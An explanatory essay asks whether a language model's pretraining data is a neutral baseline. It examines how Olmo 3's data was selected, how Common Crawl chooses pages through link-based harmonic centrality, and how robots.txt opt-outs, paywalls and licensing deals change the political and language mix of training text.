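# Is a Language Model's Pretraining Data a Neutral Baseline?

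## What pretraining data is and what it would mean for it to be neutral

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers usually build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which will continue any text it receives but does not consistently answer questions. In the second, fine-tuning (also known as post-training), developers train the base model further on sample conversations and on judgements about which answers are better, which turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

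Assistants decline some requests and hedge on others, and many have scored left of centre on political questionnaires. One explanation attributes all of these leanings to fine-tuning. On this view, the pretraining data is simply what people have written, the base model is a value-free picture of it, and the company adds values later. The pretraining data would then be a natural baseline for measuring an assistant's departures. Whether this view is right depends on how the data comes about and on what "neutral" means, which is less obvious than it seems.

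### From web pages to training text

Few developers of large models publish their pretraining data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made the data for its Olmo 3 models, in enough detail that a reader can follow a document from the web into the model.

Data collection starts with a crawl, an automated collection of pages made by following links. Much of Olmo 3's web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive. For scientific papers, the institute ran its own crawler, which started from academic sites, respected opt-outs and stayed outside paywalls. It collected 238 million PDF files. Software extracted the plain text, and the team kept English documents without too many spam keywords, which left 160 million. Deduplication, which here meant removing documents at least 75 per cent similar to another,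 took out a further 2.3 per cent. The team then filtered out private information, using another language model to distinguish documents such as bank statements from conference papers, and applied simple rules to remove files with little usable text, such as those that were more than 20 per cent numbers. This left 108 million documents, fewer than half of what the crawler had found.

Most of these decisions are sensible and hardly any are political. Mixing the sources leaves more room for discretion. After cleaning, the team had over 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and wanted about 6 trillion. To decide how much of each kind of text to include, it trained many small models on different mixtures, scored each one on a set of test tasks, fitted a statistical model that predicts the score from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. It could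 have kept the pool's proportions instead. Compared with those proportions, the chosen web text contains far more science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the team then repeated the pages that a quality classifier had scored highest. In the example Ettinger and colleagues give, the team drops the bottom 40 per cent of pages and includes the top 5 per cent seven times.

This worked by its own standard, which was a list of 54 tasks. A test model trained on the new web mixture did worse on only 13 of them. But the same procedure produced different mixtures when the team used lists that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding.

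*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) shows that every method it reviews has two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, such as the likelihood that it is a Wikipedia article, and a selection mechanism uses that number to set whether the dataset gets zero, one or several copies of the document. Somebody has to write the utility function. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the definition of quality filters as a place where developers' values can enter a model without anyone stating them. All these steps produce the pretraining distribution, which is the mix of texts and the weight each kind of text has in it.

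### What the model learns from the mix

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so as to make one quantity as small as possible. For a training text of N tokens x₁, x₂, …, that quantity is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L is the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A position adds almost nothing to L when the model confidently predicted the right token, and a lot when it confidently predicted a wrong one.

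Suppose the training text contains ten pages with a three-word sentence about taxes. On seven pages the sentence is "Taxes are necessary" and on three it is "Taxes are theft". Let q be the probability the model gives to "necessary" after "Taxes are", with the remainder going to "theft". The average loss on the third word is then

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, an even split (q = 0.5) gives a loss of 0.69. A model that assigns nearly all the probability to the majority view (q = 0.99) has a much higher loss, 1.39, because it makes the three "theft" pages so improbable. The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.61. The model therefore minimizes its loss by reproducing the frequencies in its data.

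The formula has no term for taxes and none that rewards an opinion, which is the best argument that pretraining is neutral. But the best q depends on the frequencies in the finished mix, and those can change while the web and the formula stay the same. Suppose five of the seven "necessary" pages carry the same press release, and deduplication keeps one copy. That leaves three pages on each side, and the best q drops to 0.5. If a quality filter then rates one of the "theft" pages so highly that the developer includes it seven times, the count is three to nine and the best q is 0.25.

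Real models differ from this toy in three ways that matter later. First, most contexts in a large corpus occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and its probabilities match the data only approximately. Second, the probabilities depend on all the preceding text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects on this ground to the popular description of a language model as the average of the internet, because the model learns how text continues in a given context. For example, q might be 0.95 after the opening of a trade-union newsletter and 0.1 after the opening of a libertarian blog, so it is a little odd to speak of a base model's opinion about taxes. Third, the output depends on the rule for picking a word from the probabilities. If q is 0.7, a program that always picks the most probable word will print "necessary" every time, and the minority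 view will not appear in the output even though the model still gives it some probability.

### Base models that have seen more than the web

Fine-tuning usually comes in two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on written examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between answers and train the model to give the kind they prefer. Lin stresses that both methods change the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. By contrast, the external filters that some products add block a prompt or an answer, and an operator can switch them off without changing the model.

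The difference between base and fine-tuned models used to be fairly clear. Both were trained on the web, but only fine-tuned models were also trained on conversations. The difference is much less clear now that many developers add a phase called midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as an intermediate phase between pretraining and post-training. In Olmo 3, midtraining covers 100 billion tokens, only about 27 per cent of which come from web pages. About 58 per cent are synthetic, meaning that models or other programs generated or rewrote the text. The synthetic text includes mathematics problems, flashcards made from Reddit threads, reasoning transcripts from Google's Gemini, and part of a collection that the institute had built for supervised fine-tuning. The rest is code and scientific papers. Ettinger and colleagues say they included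 the instruction data and reasoning transcripts to prepare the model for post-training. Midtraining accounts for less than 2 per cent of the tokens Olmo 3 is trained on before fine-tuning, and the institute still releases the resulting model as Olmo 3 Base.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on synthetic text. Their pretraining corpus includes examples of instruction following, so they need no separate stage to learn it. For comparison, the researchers trained two models of the same design, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question until it was fine-tuned. How much a base model behaves like an assistant therefore depends partly on what its developer put in the corpus, and anyone who compares an assistant with its base model to see what fine-tuning added needs to know how much of that behavior pretraining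 had already taught.

### The neutrality claim and who has made it

The strongest version of the claim is roughly that pretraining takes text as people wrote it, in the proportions in which it exists, and fits a model to it with a formula that contains no opinions. On this view, the base model is therefore a value-free picture of the internet. Any moral or political leaning in the assistant comes from fine-tuning, so a developer who wants a neutral assistant should move away from the base model as little as possible.

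The claim appears mostly as an assumption, and some of its clearest statements come from people who reject it. Lin says it is common to picture "a value-neutral base model with a thin, detachable 'alignment layer' on top", but names nobody who does. Lin also searched the AI policies of several scientific publishers for misconceptions about language models, and this one does not appear in them explicitly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe post-training research as assuming that pretraining yields "a relatively neutral substrate", whose values later training then shapes. They infer this from what researchers have chosen to work on, but someone might concentrate on fine-tuning because it is cheap, without believing anything in particular about pretraining.

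*Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, is more direct, though it states only an expectation. It introduces a study of models' opinions by suggesting that systems which predict words from what others have written "should automatically reflect popular opinion in the broadest sense". If so, a base model would reflect opinions in the proportions in which the public holds them, as an opinion poll is meant to do.

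The nearest thing to evidence for the claim comes from an older paper, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 assistants and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most tests placed most of the assistants left of centre. The base models scored close to the middle, and Rozado wrote of their "apparent political neutrality", which suggested that pretraining on internet documents might do little to give models political preferences. Rozado also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on under 8 million tokens of left-leaning or right-leaning text, and each version moved in the intended direction.

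Rozado's base-model result is weak. The base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by random answers, which also score as centrist, so the questionnaires cannot establish that a model is neutral. On average, 42 per cent of the base models' responses were invalid, against 11 per cent for the assistants. When software matched a response to one of the permitted answers, a human reader agreed with the match only 56 per cent of the time for base models, against 93 per cent for assistants. Rozado called the finding "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive" and left open that the pretraining data could contain a leaning that appears only once fine-tuning has made the model coherent enough to answer. The fine-tuning experiment does not settle this either, because it shows that fine-tuning can give a model a leaning, and pretraining may already have given it one. *What Is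 The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) supports that possibility, reporting that the political skew of training corpora correlates strongly with the stances of most of the base models it examined.

Lin concludes that there is no value-neutral baseline to recover, because pretraining already reflects the norms, omissions and sampling biases of its data. This general argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how large the effects are or which way they go. It would apply equally to a corpus with a trivial slant and to one written by a government.

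### Four senses of neutral

Some of the disagreement is about the word "neutral," which can mean at least four things here. People easily mistake evidence that the data is neutral in one sense for evidence that it is neutral in another.

Data is *untouched* if nobody chose what went into it. It is *representative* if it matches a population in some stated respect. The word means nothing until someone names the population, which could be web pages, the people who write them, or the citizens of a country. Data is *impartial* if it favours no side of a contested question, however common each side's view is. It is *inert* if it has no effect on the assistant that developers later make from the base model.

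The tax pages can be neutral in one of these senses and fail in another. Suppose the ten pages are all the pages that exist on the subject, and a developer uses every one unchanged. The data is then untouched and perfectly representative of web pages, but it is not representative of authors. Five of the seven "necessary" pages came from one press office, so if that office counts as one author and a different person wrote each of the other pages, there are three authors on each side. The data is also not impartial, since one side has more than twice as much text as the other. A developer could balance the number of pages by discarding four "necessary" ones, but then the data would no longer be untouched.

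Calling a base model a picture of the internet implies that its data is untouched and representative. The view that an assistant's values all come from fine-tuning requires instead that the data be inert, meaning that it has no effect on those values after fine-tuning. Someone who holds this view could accept that the web is slanted, as long as fine-tuning removes the slant. Tice and colleagues found that models whose pretraining data differed only in its text about AI still behaved differently after identical fine-tuning, so that kind of text was not inert.

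An assistant's impartial answers do not prove that its pretraining data had no political influence on it. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning. The base model contains a structured pattern that tracks partisan orientation. Fine-tuning left the pattern in place but disconnected it from the output, so the assistant sounds neutral. Tam suspects that this neutrality is more fragile than it looks. The study covers only one fairly small model. The pattern is also not a bias by itself, because a model needs some internal representation of partisanship to know what the parties stand for.

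## Common Crawl: how the most used web archive chooses its pages

Most developers who disclose the source of their web text get it from Common Crawl, a small American non-profit that collects web pages. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, where he had begun to worry that the company's hoard of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted researchers and small companies to have the same kind of data.

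Common Crawl's archive holds more than 10 petabytes, and the organisation has a staff of about 18, according to its *About* page. It releases a new crawl roughly once a month, and the one for November 2026 contains 2.2 billion pages, according to its *Blog*. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used a filtered version of the archive. The archive supplied more than 80 per cent of GPT-3's training tokens. BigScience, an international project to build an open model, included the archive because leaving it out would have made comparisons with earlier models unreliable.

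### A score made of links

Between 2013 and 2016 Common Crawl found new pages mostly through lists of addresses that other organisations donated, notably the search engine start-up blekko. The donations dwindled, and simply following every link tends to bring in a lot of spam. Since 2017 the crawler has relied on a score called harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach a domain (a site's registered name, such as nasa.gov) by following links from other domains. For a domain x, the score is

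H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. If no chain of links leads from y to x, y adds zero to the sum.

For example, two hypothetical sites, A and B, can each be reached from five other domains. Three domains link directly to A and the other two are two links away, so A's score is 3 × 1 + 2 × ½ = 4. Only one domain links directly to B and the other four are three links away, so B's score is 1 + 4 × ⅓ ≈ 2.33.

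The formula does not include what either site publishes. It also treats all linking domains alike, whereas Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important sites. The crawl engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality is better at avoiding spam. Still, a link from a well-connected site raises a score far more than a link from an obscure one, because it shortens the path from many other sites. Suppose 1,000 domains link directly to a hub, and neither the hub nor any of them can yet reach site B. If the hub adds a link to B, B gains 1 from the hub and ½ from each of the thousand domains, so its score rises from 2.33 to 503.33. A link from a site that nobody links to would have added 1.

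### From scores to pages

In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack describes the remaining steps, drawing mainly on mid-2023 interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. Each crawl starts from a database of known addresses, which held 25 billion in August 2023. Each address inherits its domain's score. The software then adds points for pages it has never fetched, or has not fetched for a while, and subtracts points for recently fetched ones. It takes the highest-scoring addresses until it reaches the month's quota. It also limits how many pages it takes from each domain, and allows more from domains with higher scores.

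The score therefore affects both whether a site is included and how many of its pages are, without anyone at Common Crawl having to look at the site. Suppose the quota runs out at a score of 3. Site A's pages are included, but site B's are left out unless they have waited long enough to gain another 0.67 points. If a bigger quota lowers the cut-off to 2, both sites are included, but A might contribute 400 pages and B only 50.

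Common Crawl's copies of even prominent sites are far from complete. In December 2019 its crawler fetched 128,000 addresses from jpl.nasa.gov, the site of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, Sebastian Nagel noted that this was about a tenth of what Bing and Google showed. He explained that the crawler has to sample pages and limit how many it takes from each domain.

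The quota is partly a judgement about quality. The director told Baack that stopping at three billion pages gave "a pretty good sampling" and that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk. Monthly crawls had three to five billion pages in the years before the interviews, but have had about two billion in 2026. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, or about 65 pages per domain. The link graph for the June, July and August crawls contains 119.7 million domains, so Common Crawl had links for about 3.6 times as many domains as it took pages from in August.

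In 2023, the crawler had already fetched about half of the addresses in each monthly crawl. In August 2026, about two thirds were repeats and only 0.7 billion were new. Some of this repetition is deliberate, because pages change. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler estimates how quickly each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, which leaves room for new and fast-changing ones. An old, stable page may therefore be missing from this month's crawl but present in one from three years ago. Developers usually combine several crawls, so their data also depends on which months they choose.

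In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, three Common Crawl engineers (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) tried to measure how unevenly the crawler returns to sites. They started from a model in which the crawler is equally likely to fetch any domain and every domain is equally likely to disappear. Under that model, the overlap between two crawls would shrink towards zero as the time between them grew. The observed overlap fits better if about 40 per cent of the domains within the crawler's reach form a permanent core that it fetches every time, while the rest come and go.

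This core takes up more than 40 per cent of any single crawl. For example, if the crawler fetches all of the core and half of the other domains, the core's share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 per cent. A fixed core is an idealisation, and Paris and colleagues find that the remaining domains aren't uniform either. But a site on the edge of the link graph clearly has a different chance of appearing in a crawl from one near the middle.

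### Which web the archive contains

Staff at Common Crawl object when others describe the archive as a copy of the internet. The crawl engineer told Baack that, given how many web addresses exist, the archive is "very, very small". The director called it an "academic sampling of the web".

Common Crawl also misses some material for reasons largely unrelated to centrality scores. Facebook has one of the highest centrality ranks of any domain, but it is largely absent because it blocks the crawler, as other large social networks do. The archive consists almost entirely of web pages and rarely includes PDFs, so the Allen Institute's separate crawl for scientific papers added material that Common Crawl mostly lacked.

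The imbalance between languages is the easiest to measure. The figures below come from the 2026 paper *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, which compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) | Share of world speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 |
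| German | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |

English's share of Common Crawl is more than twice its share of speakers, while Arabic's is about a sixth of its share of speakers. Much of this imbalance presumably reflects who publishes on the web, but the crawler adds to it because it runs from the United States, and sites with several language versions often serve the English one to American visitors. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates that 15 per cent of all websites are multilingual, against 33.7 per cent of the million most visited. If the most linked sites resemble the most visited ones, this problem is more common on the sites the crawler favours.

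It is hard to say how much of the imbalance comes from the web and how much from the crawler, because nobody has a list of all web pages to compare the archive with. Researchers can show that the archive does not represent the world's speakers, but for now they can't settle whether it represents web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which uses Common Crawl as its sample of the web, says that the web "is not an enumerable population at any point in time". It calls the archive the best available stand-in, with coverage that is "neither complete nor uniform". The crawl engineer thought the data "reasonably representative" but also told Baack that he understood the web less every year.

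### Does declining to judge content make the selection neutral?

Common Crawl deliberately leaves objectionable pages in its archive because some users need them. For example, measuring how common hate speech is in a country requires an archive that still contains it. Users can discard pages they don't want, but they can't restore pages that the archive lacks. The director told Baack that anyone who wants to change what a language model does has to act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

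This is a good argument against deleting pages for what they say. Common Crawl makes one exception, for spam. In 2011 the organisation argued for keeping spam, since people who build spam filters need examples. Now staff watch for it and step in by hand, because the crawler can get into a network of junk sites that link to one another and spend most of a crawl there. If nobody judged what was worth fetching, the archive could end up being mostly advertisements (the director's example is advertisements for blenders).

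The argument does not justify link-based selection, though, because that selection also happens during ingestion. Paris and colleagues observe that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. A site excluded because few others link to it is as unavailable to the researcher as one removed for its opinions.

The crawler applies the same link-based formula to a socialist magazine and a conservative one, which rules out bias from staff favouring pages they agree with. But the links come from people who run websites, and they are not a random sample of any population. Baack argues that the method makes sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to appear. He infers this from how the method works, without counting the missing sites, so the size of the effect is unknown, but its direction is hard to doubt for a community whose sites get few links from outside it.

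Site owners can also work to raise their rank by putting effort and money into getting links. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking* (Burns, 2026) describes marketers who track their clients' harmonic centrality in the hope of getting more of their text into training data. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, suggests that one link from a site deep in the web's core may help more than dozens from isolated sites, which matches the arithmetic above. This has not been shown to change models' output, and Burns thinks the sites that chatbots cite most are probably cited mainly for their genuine authority.

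Another defence of favouring well-linked sites would be that they are better, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), who also works for Common Crawl, tested the idea with ten classifiers that developers use to pick training text, some for general quality and some for topics such as science. He took pages from an early 2024 crawl and simulated fetching only a tenth of them. Taking the most central hosts first (a host is a domain or part of one, such as jpl.nasa.gov) collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as taking hosts in random order. A crawler given the locations of the high-scoring pages in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

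Ostendorff also compared Common Crawl's coverage of each of 5.7 million hosts with the share of each host's pages that passed an IBM quality filter. The two were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). He estimates that the crawl left 58 million good pages unfetched at addresses it already had, many of them on news sites and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. "Good" means only that a classifier rated a page as likely to be useful for training, and ratings differ between classifiers, especially for pages that are not in English.

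In the same simulation, ranking by links reduced variety. Random order reached hosts under 422 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .ke), while centrality order reached only 223. All of these pages had already passed Common Crawl's own selection, so the comparison doesn't cover sites the crawler never visited.

Random selection isn't neutral, because the result depends on whether the crawler draws pages or domains. If it drew pages, the sites with the most pages would dominate, and a junk network can generate pages without limit. If it drew domains and took the same number of pages from each, a hobby blog would count as much as Wikipedia. Ostendorff proposes reading about three pages from each host, then fetching more from the hosts that score well. This method found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. But it would make the crawl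 depend on a judgement of content, and Ostendorff warns that languages and regions the classifiers rate poorly could get a smaller share of the crawl.

In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, another mailing-list thread, a contributor close to the archive acknowledges that favouring "important" domains "involves making some choices" and asks for independent measurements of them. The organisation has begun to correct the balance deliberately. In *Q2 2026 Update*, executive director Skrenta (2026) says that the dataset "should be representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. To that end, volunteers have suggested sites in languages other than English, and Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, reports that the team has added over 4,700 of their addresses to the list from which it looks for new pages. That is a tiny number beside two billion,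 although each address can lead the crawler to others. Any gain in representativeness therefore comes from people choosing pages by their language.

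## Opt-outs, paywalls and licences: whose text leaves the training data

Common Crawl can only archive pages whose owners allow it, and since 2023 many owners have stopped allowing it. Some opt out, some put their text behind a paywall, and some sell access to one developer and refuse the rest. These measures will change the balance of views in training data if some kinds of site use them more than others, even though nobody designed them to do so.

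### How an opt-out works

The usual opt-out is robots.txt, a plain text file that a site keeps at a fixed address such as example.com/robots.txt. A well-behaved crawler reads it before fetching anything else. The format dates from 1994, when site owners mostly wanted to stop badly written crawlers from overloading their servers. It lists crawlers by name, with the parts of the site each may or may not visit. These two lines tell GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away from an entire site:

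```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The owner must also add separate lines for Common Crawl's CCBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and any other crawler they want to keep out. Many owners get this wrong. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the sites behind three large training corpora and found that 4.5 per cent of them had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not ClaudeBot. Owners also forget the less famous companies. Among the largest sites in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl from 2019, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9 per cent of the tokens in April 2024, while blocks on Meta covered 4.1 per cent. Two developers who obeyed every robots.txt file would therefore have collected noticeably different text.

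An opt-out also applies only to a particular web address. If a newspaper blocks CCBot and a blog reprints one of its articles, the crawler can still take the article from the blog. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, add that rights holders often have no control over the robots.txt file of the site that hosts their work, and that an opt-out does not affect models already trained on that work.

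Owners can say more in their terms of service, but these are written in prose, which crawlers generally ignore. Longpre and colleagues estimate that terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4's tokens, while robots.txt restricted about 5 per cent. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that 60 per cent of the samples from the 50 biggest domains in a huge collection of captioned images came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

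Newer opt-out signals specify a use of the text instead of a crawler. In 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, introduced a robots.txt line that lets a site tell all crawlers "ai-train=no". In November 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a proposed robots.txt signal against AI training. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the four have promised to honour the signal on different timetables, but that nothing forces them to.

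### Whose decision an opt-out is

European Union law lets anyone mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and it obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to respect such reservations. The rule assumes that each rights holder decides whether to reserve their text. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked who makes that decision in practice.

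An October 2026 crawl covered all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded. Of the 3,445,751 sites that answered, 45,837 had opted out of AI training, from 0.70 per cent on the German list to 3.82 per cent on the Czech one. Comparing their files with the templates of companies that host websites or sell website software showed that settings these companies had switched on by default produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs, 71 per cent of the Slovak ones and 15 to 20 per cent in the other three countries.

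Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak defaults come from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Lawenda looked up old copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the same line, which allows search and disallows AI training, had appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. If Shoptet had not added it and the shops had done nothing themselves, the Czech rate would be 0.84 per cent and the Slovak rate 0.88 per cent. The raw figures therefore don't show that Czech website owners object to AI training and German ones don't mind.

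Default settings also explain which sites stay in the training data. When a platform opts its customers out by default, between 60 and 95 per cent of its sites carry the opt-out. When customers have to switch it on, as with Squarespace or Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt, at most 2.1 per cent do. So the text available to a developer who respects these signals depends heavily on the defaults a few software companies choose, including the choice to leave the opt-out off.

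The Shoptet line does not stop anyone from fetching a page, and all the shops in the census are in Common Crawl's records. Their text leaves the training data only if a developer later looks for the line and removes that text. A block on CCBot applies earlier, when pages are crawled, so sites that use one rarely appear in research that takes its list of sites from Common Crawl.

Lawenda could measure this in Slovakia because its registry publishes every registered domain. In a random sample from the registry, 4.30 per cent of reachable sites had opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent of those also on the Common Crawl list. The list understates the opt-out rate by 1.36 percentage points, or about a third. Almost all of the difference comes from sites that block CCBot, which make up 2.75 per cent of the sites missing from the list and 0.35 per cent of those on it. Opt-outs that don't mention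 CCBot were about equally common in both groups. The other four registries don't publish their lists, so the gap there is unknown.

### Large sites and reputable news sites

An opt-out rate of 4 per cent sounds too small to matter. But sites that opt out tend to be big. In Lawenda's five countries, sites on a list of the world's most popular domains opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Longpre and colleagues found the same when they ranked domains by how much text they supply. Restrictive robots.txt files covered 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 largest domains and 3.4 per cent of a random sample. (The random sample came from domains present in all three corpora, so it probably leaves out the most obscure part of the web.)

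About half of those 2,000 domains are news sites or periodicals, compared with one in twenty in the random sample. Restrictions also grew fastest for news. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the restricted share of news text in the largest domains rose from 3 per cent to nearly 45 per cent. Across the three corpora as a whole, the restricted share rose from about 1 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent of tokens, so a developer who obeyed the files would have lost a much larger share of the news than of the text overall.

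*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,179 reputable news sites with 493 misinformation sites, all with a robots.txt file. It uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses the accuracy and politics of outlets by hand. As of May 2025, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23 and 4.6 per cent. Popularity explains only part of the gap, which appears among sites ranked below roughly the 10,000 most visited.

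Suppose the web had 900 reputable and 100 misinformation sites, all of equal size, so that misinformation made up 10 per cent of the text. If a developer drops every site that blocks any AI crawler, 360 reputable sites and about 91 misinformation sites remain. Misinformation now makes up 91 of 451 sites, so its share of the text has doubled to 20 per cent. The increase is slightly smaller for a developer who relies on Common Crawl, because only blocks on its crawler, CCBot, count. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that 48.3 per cent of reputable sites and 3.1 per cent of misinformation sites block CCBot, which would leave misinformation with about 17 per cent of the text.

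There are several reasons to doubt that real training data has shifted this much. The comparison covers what sites declare, and some servers simply refuse a crawler whatever their robots.txt says. When the researchers' program introduced itself as ClaudeBot, 24.8 per cent of the reputable sites turned it away, and so did 25.6 per cent of the misinformation sites. On that measure there is no gap at all. (For another name associated with Anthropic there was one, 18.0 against 10.2 per cent.)

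Some crawlers also ignore the file. In 2025 tests, the crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it, but Hutiri and colleagues cite evidence that compliance falls as the rules get stricter and that some bots pose as others with more access. Nakashima (2026), *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, comes from a local newsroom that had to find another way to keep the bots out. If crawlers ignore the blocks, the reputable sites stay in the data against their owners' wishes.

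Old crawls matter more, I suspect, than either of these for models built from public archives.

 

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl. More than 20 per cent of its text collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, had blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, from those pages. Blocking the crawler keeps new articles out of the archive but does not remove those already collected. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it stop scraping publishers' sites and remove protected material from its datasets, as Southern (2026) reports in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*.

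The illustration shows only the effect of opt-outs. Developers can also filter out misinformation after collecting it and pay to license some of the missing journalism.

Opt-out rates also differ by outlets' political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, among 3,668 news outlets, 58.0 per cent of those rated neutral blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 4.1 per cent of the right-leaning ones. If the three groups had started with equal amounts of text, neutral outlets would supply 19 per cent of the text that remained after obeying these blocks, left-leaning outlets 37 per cent and right-leaning outlets 44 per cent.

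A second measure in the same paper covers about 15,000 sites of all kinds and places each one by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter. Of the sites with a mixed audience, 18.5 per cent blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7 per cent of strongly partisan sites on each side. On both measures, centrist sites are the most likely to withdraw their text, but the results differ on whether the left withdraws more than the right.

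In FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7 per cent in 2020 to 31.0 per cent in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that opt-outs caused this rise. Elsewhere they report much larger increases when they compare the years before and after 2023, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

### Paywalls and deals

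Paywalls, like opt-outs, are more common on large sites. Longpre and colleagues found them on 24.6 per cent of the 2,000 largest domains and 1.6 per cent of the random sample. Many publishers leave some pages open, so a paywall rarely removes a whole site from the training data. Sites with paywalls still supplied between 4 and 11 per cent of the tokens in the three corpora.

Some publishers now use robots.txt to refuse every crawler except those they list, instead of refusing only the ones they name. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time were doing this by June 2026. The Wall Street Journal had joined them by November, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). This default shuts out a university or a new company even if the publisher has never considered whether to admit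 it.

The developers on the list have often paid. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked its competitors'. More deals followed in late 2026. Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*), and Condé Nast signed a multi-year contract with Meta (Davies 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

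Some licensed text is not used for pretraining. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) draws on a list of deals kept by Rob Kelly, who finds that they include training less and less often. Publishers can instead charge for text that a product looks up while answering a question. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) explains that the Internet Licensing Collective, whose first customer is Yahoo, pays publishers for this kind of use. The amount depends on how much of a publisher's text the product uses and whether it gives credit, according to an extract that Deck (2026) published for Nieman Lab. A newspaper can therefore earn money from AI companies without its articles being used to pretrain the next base model.

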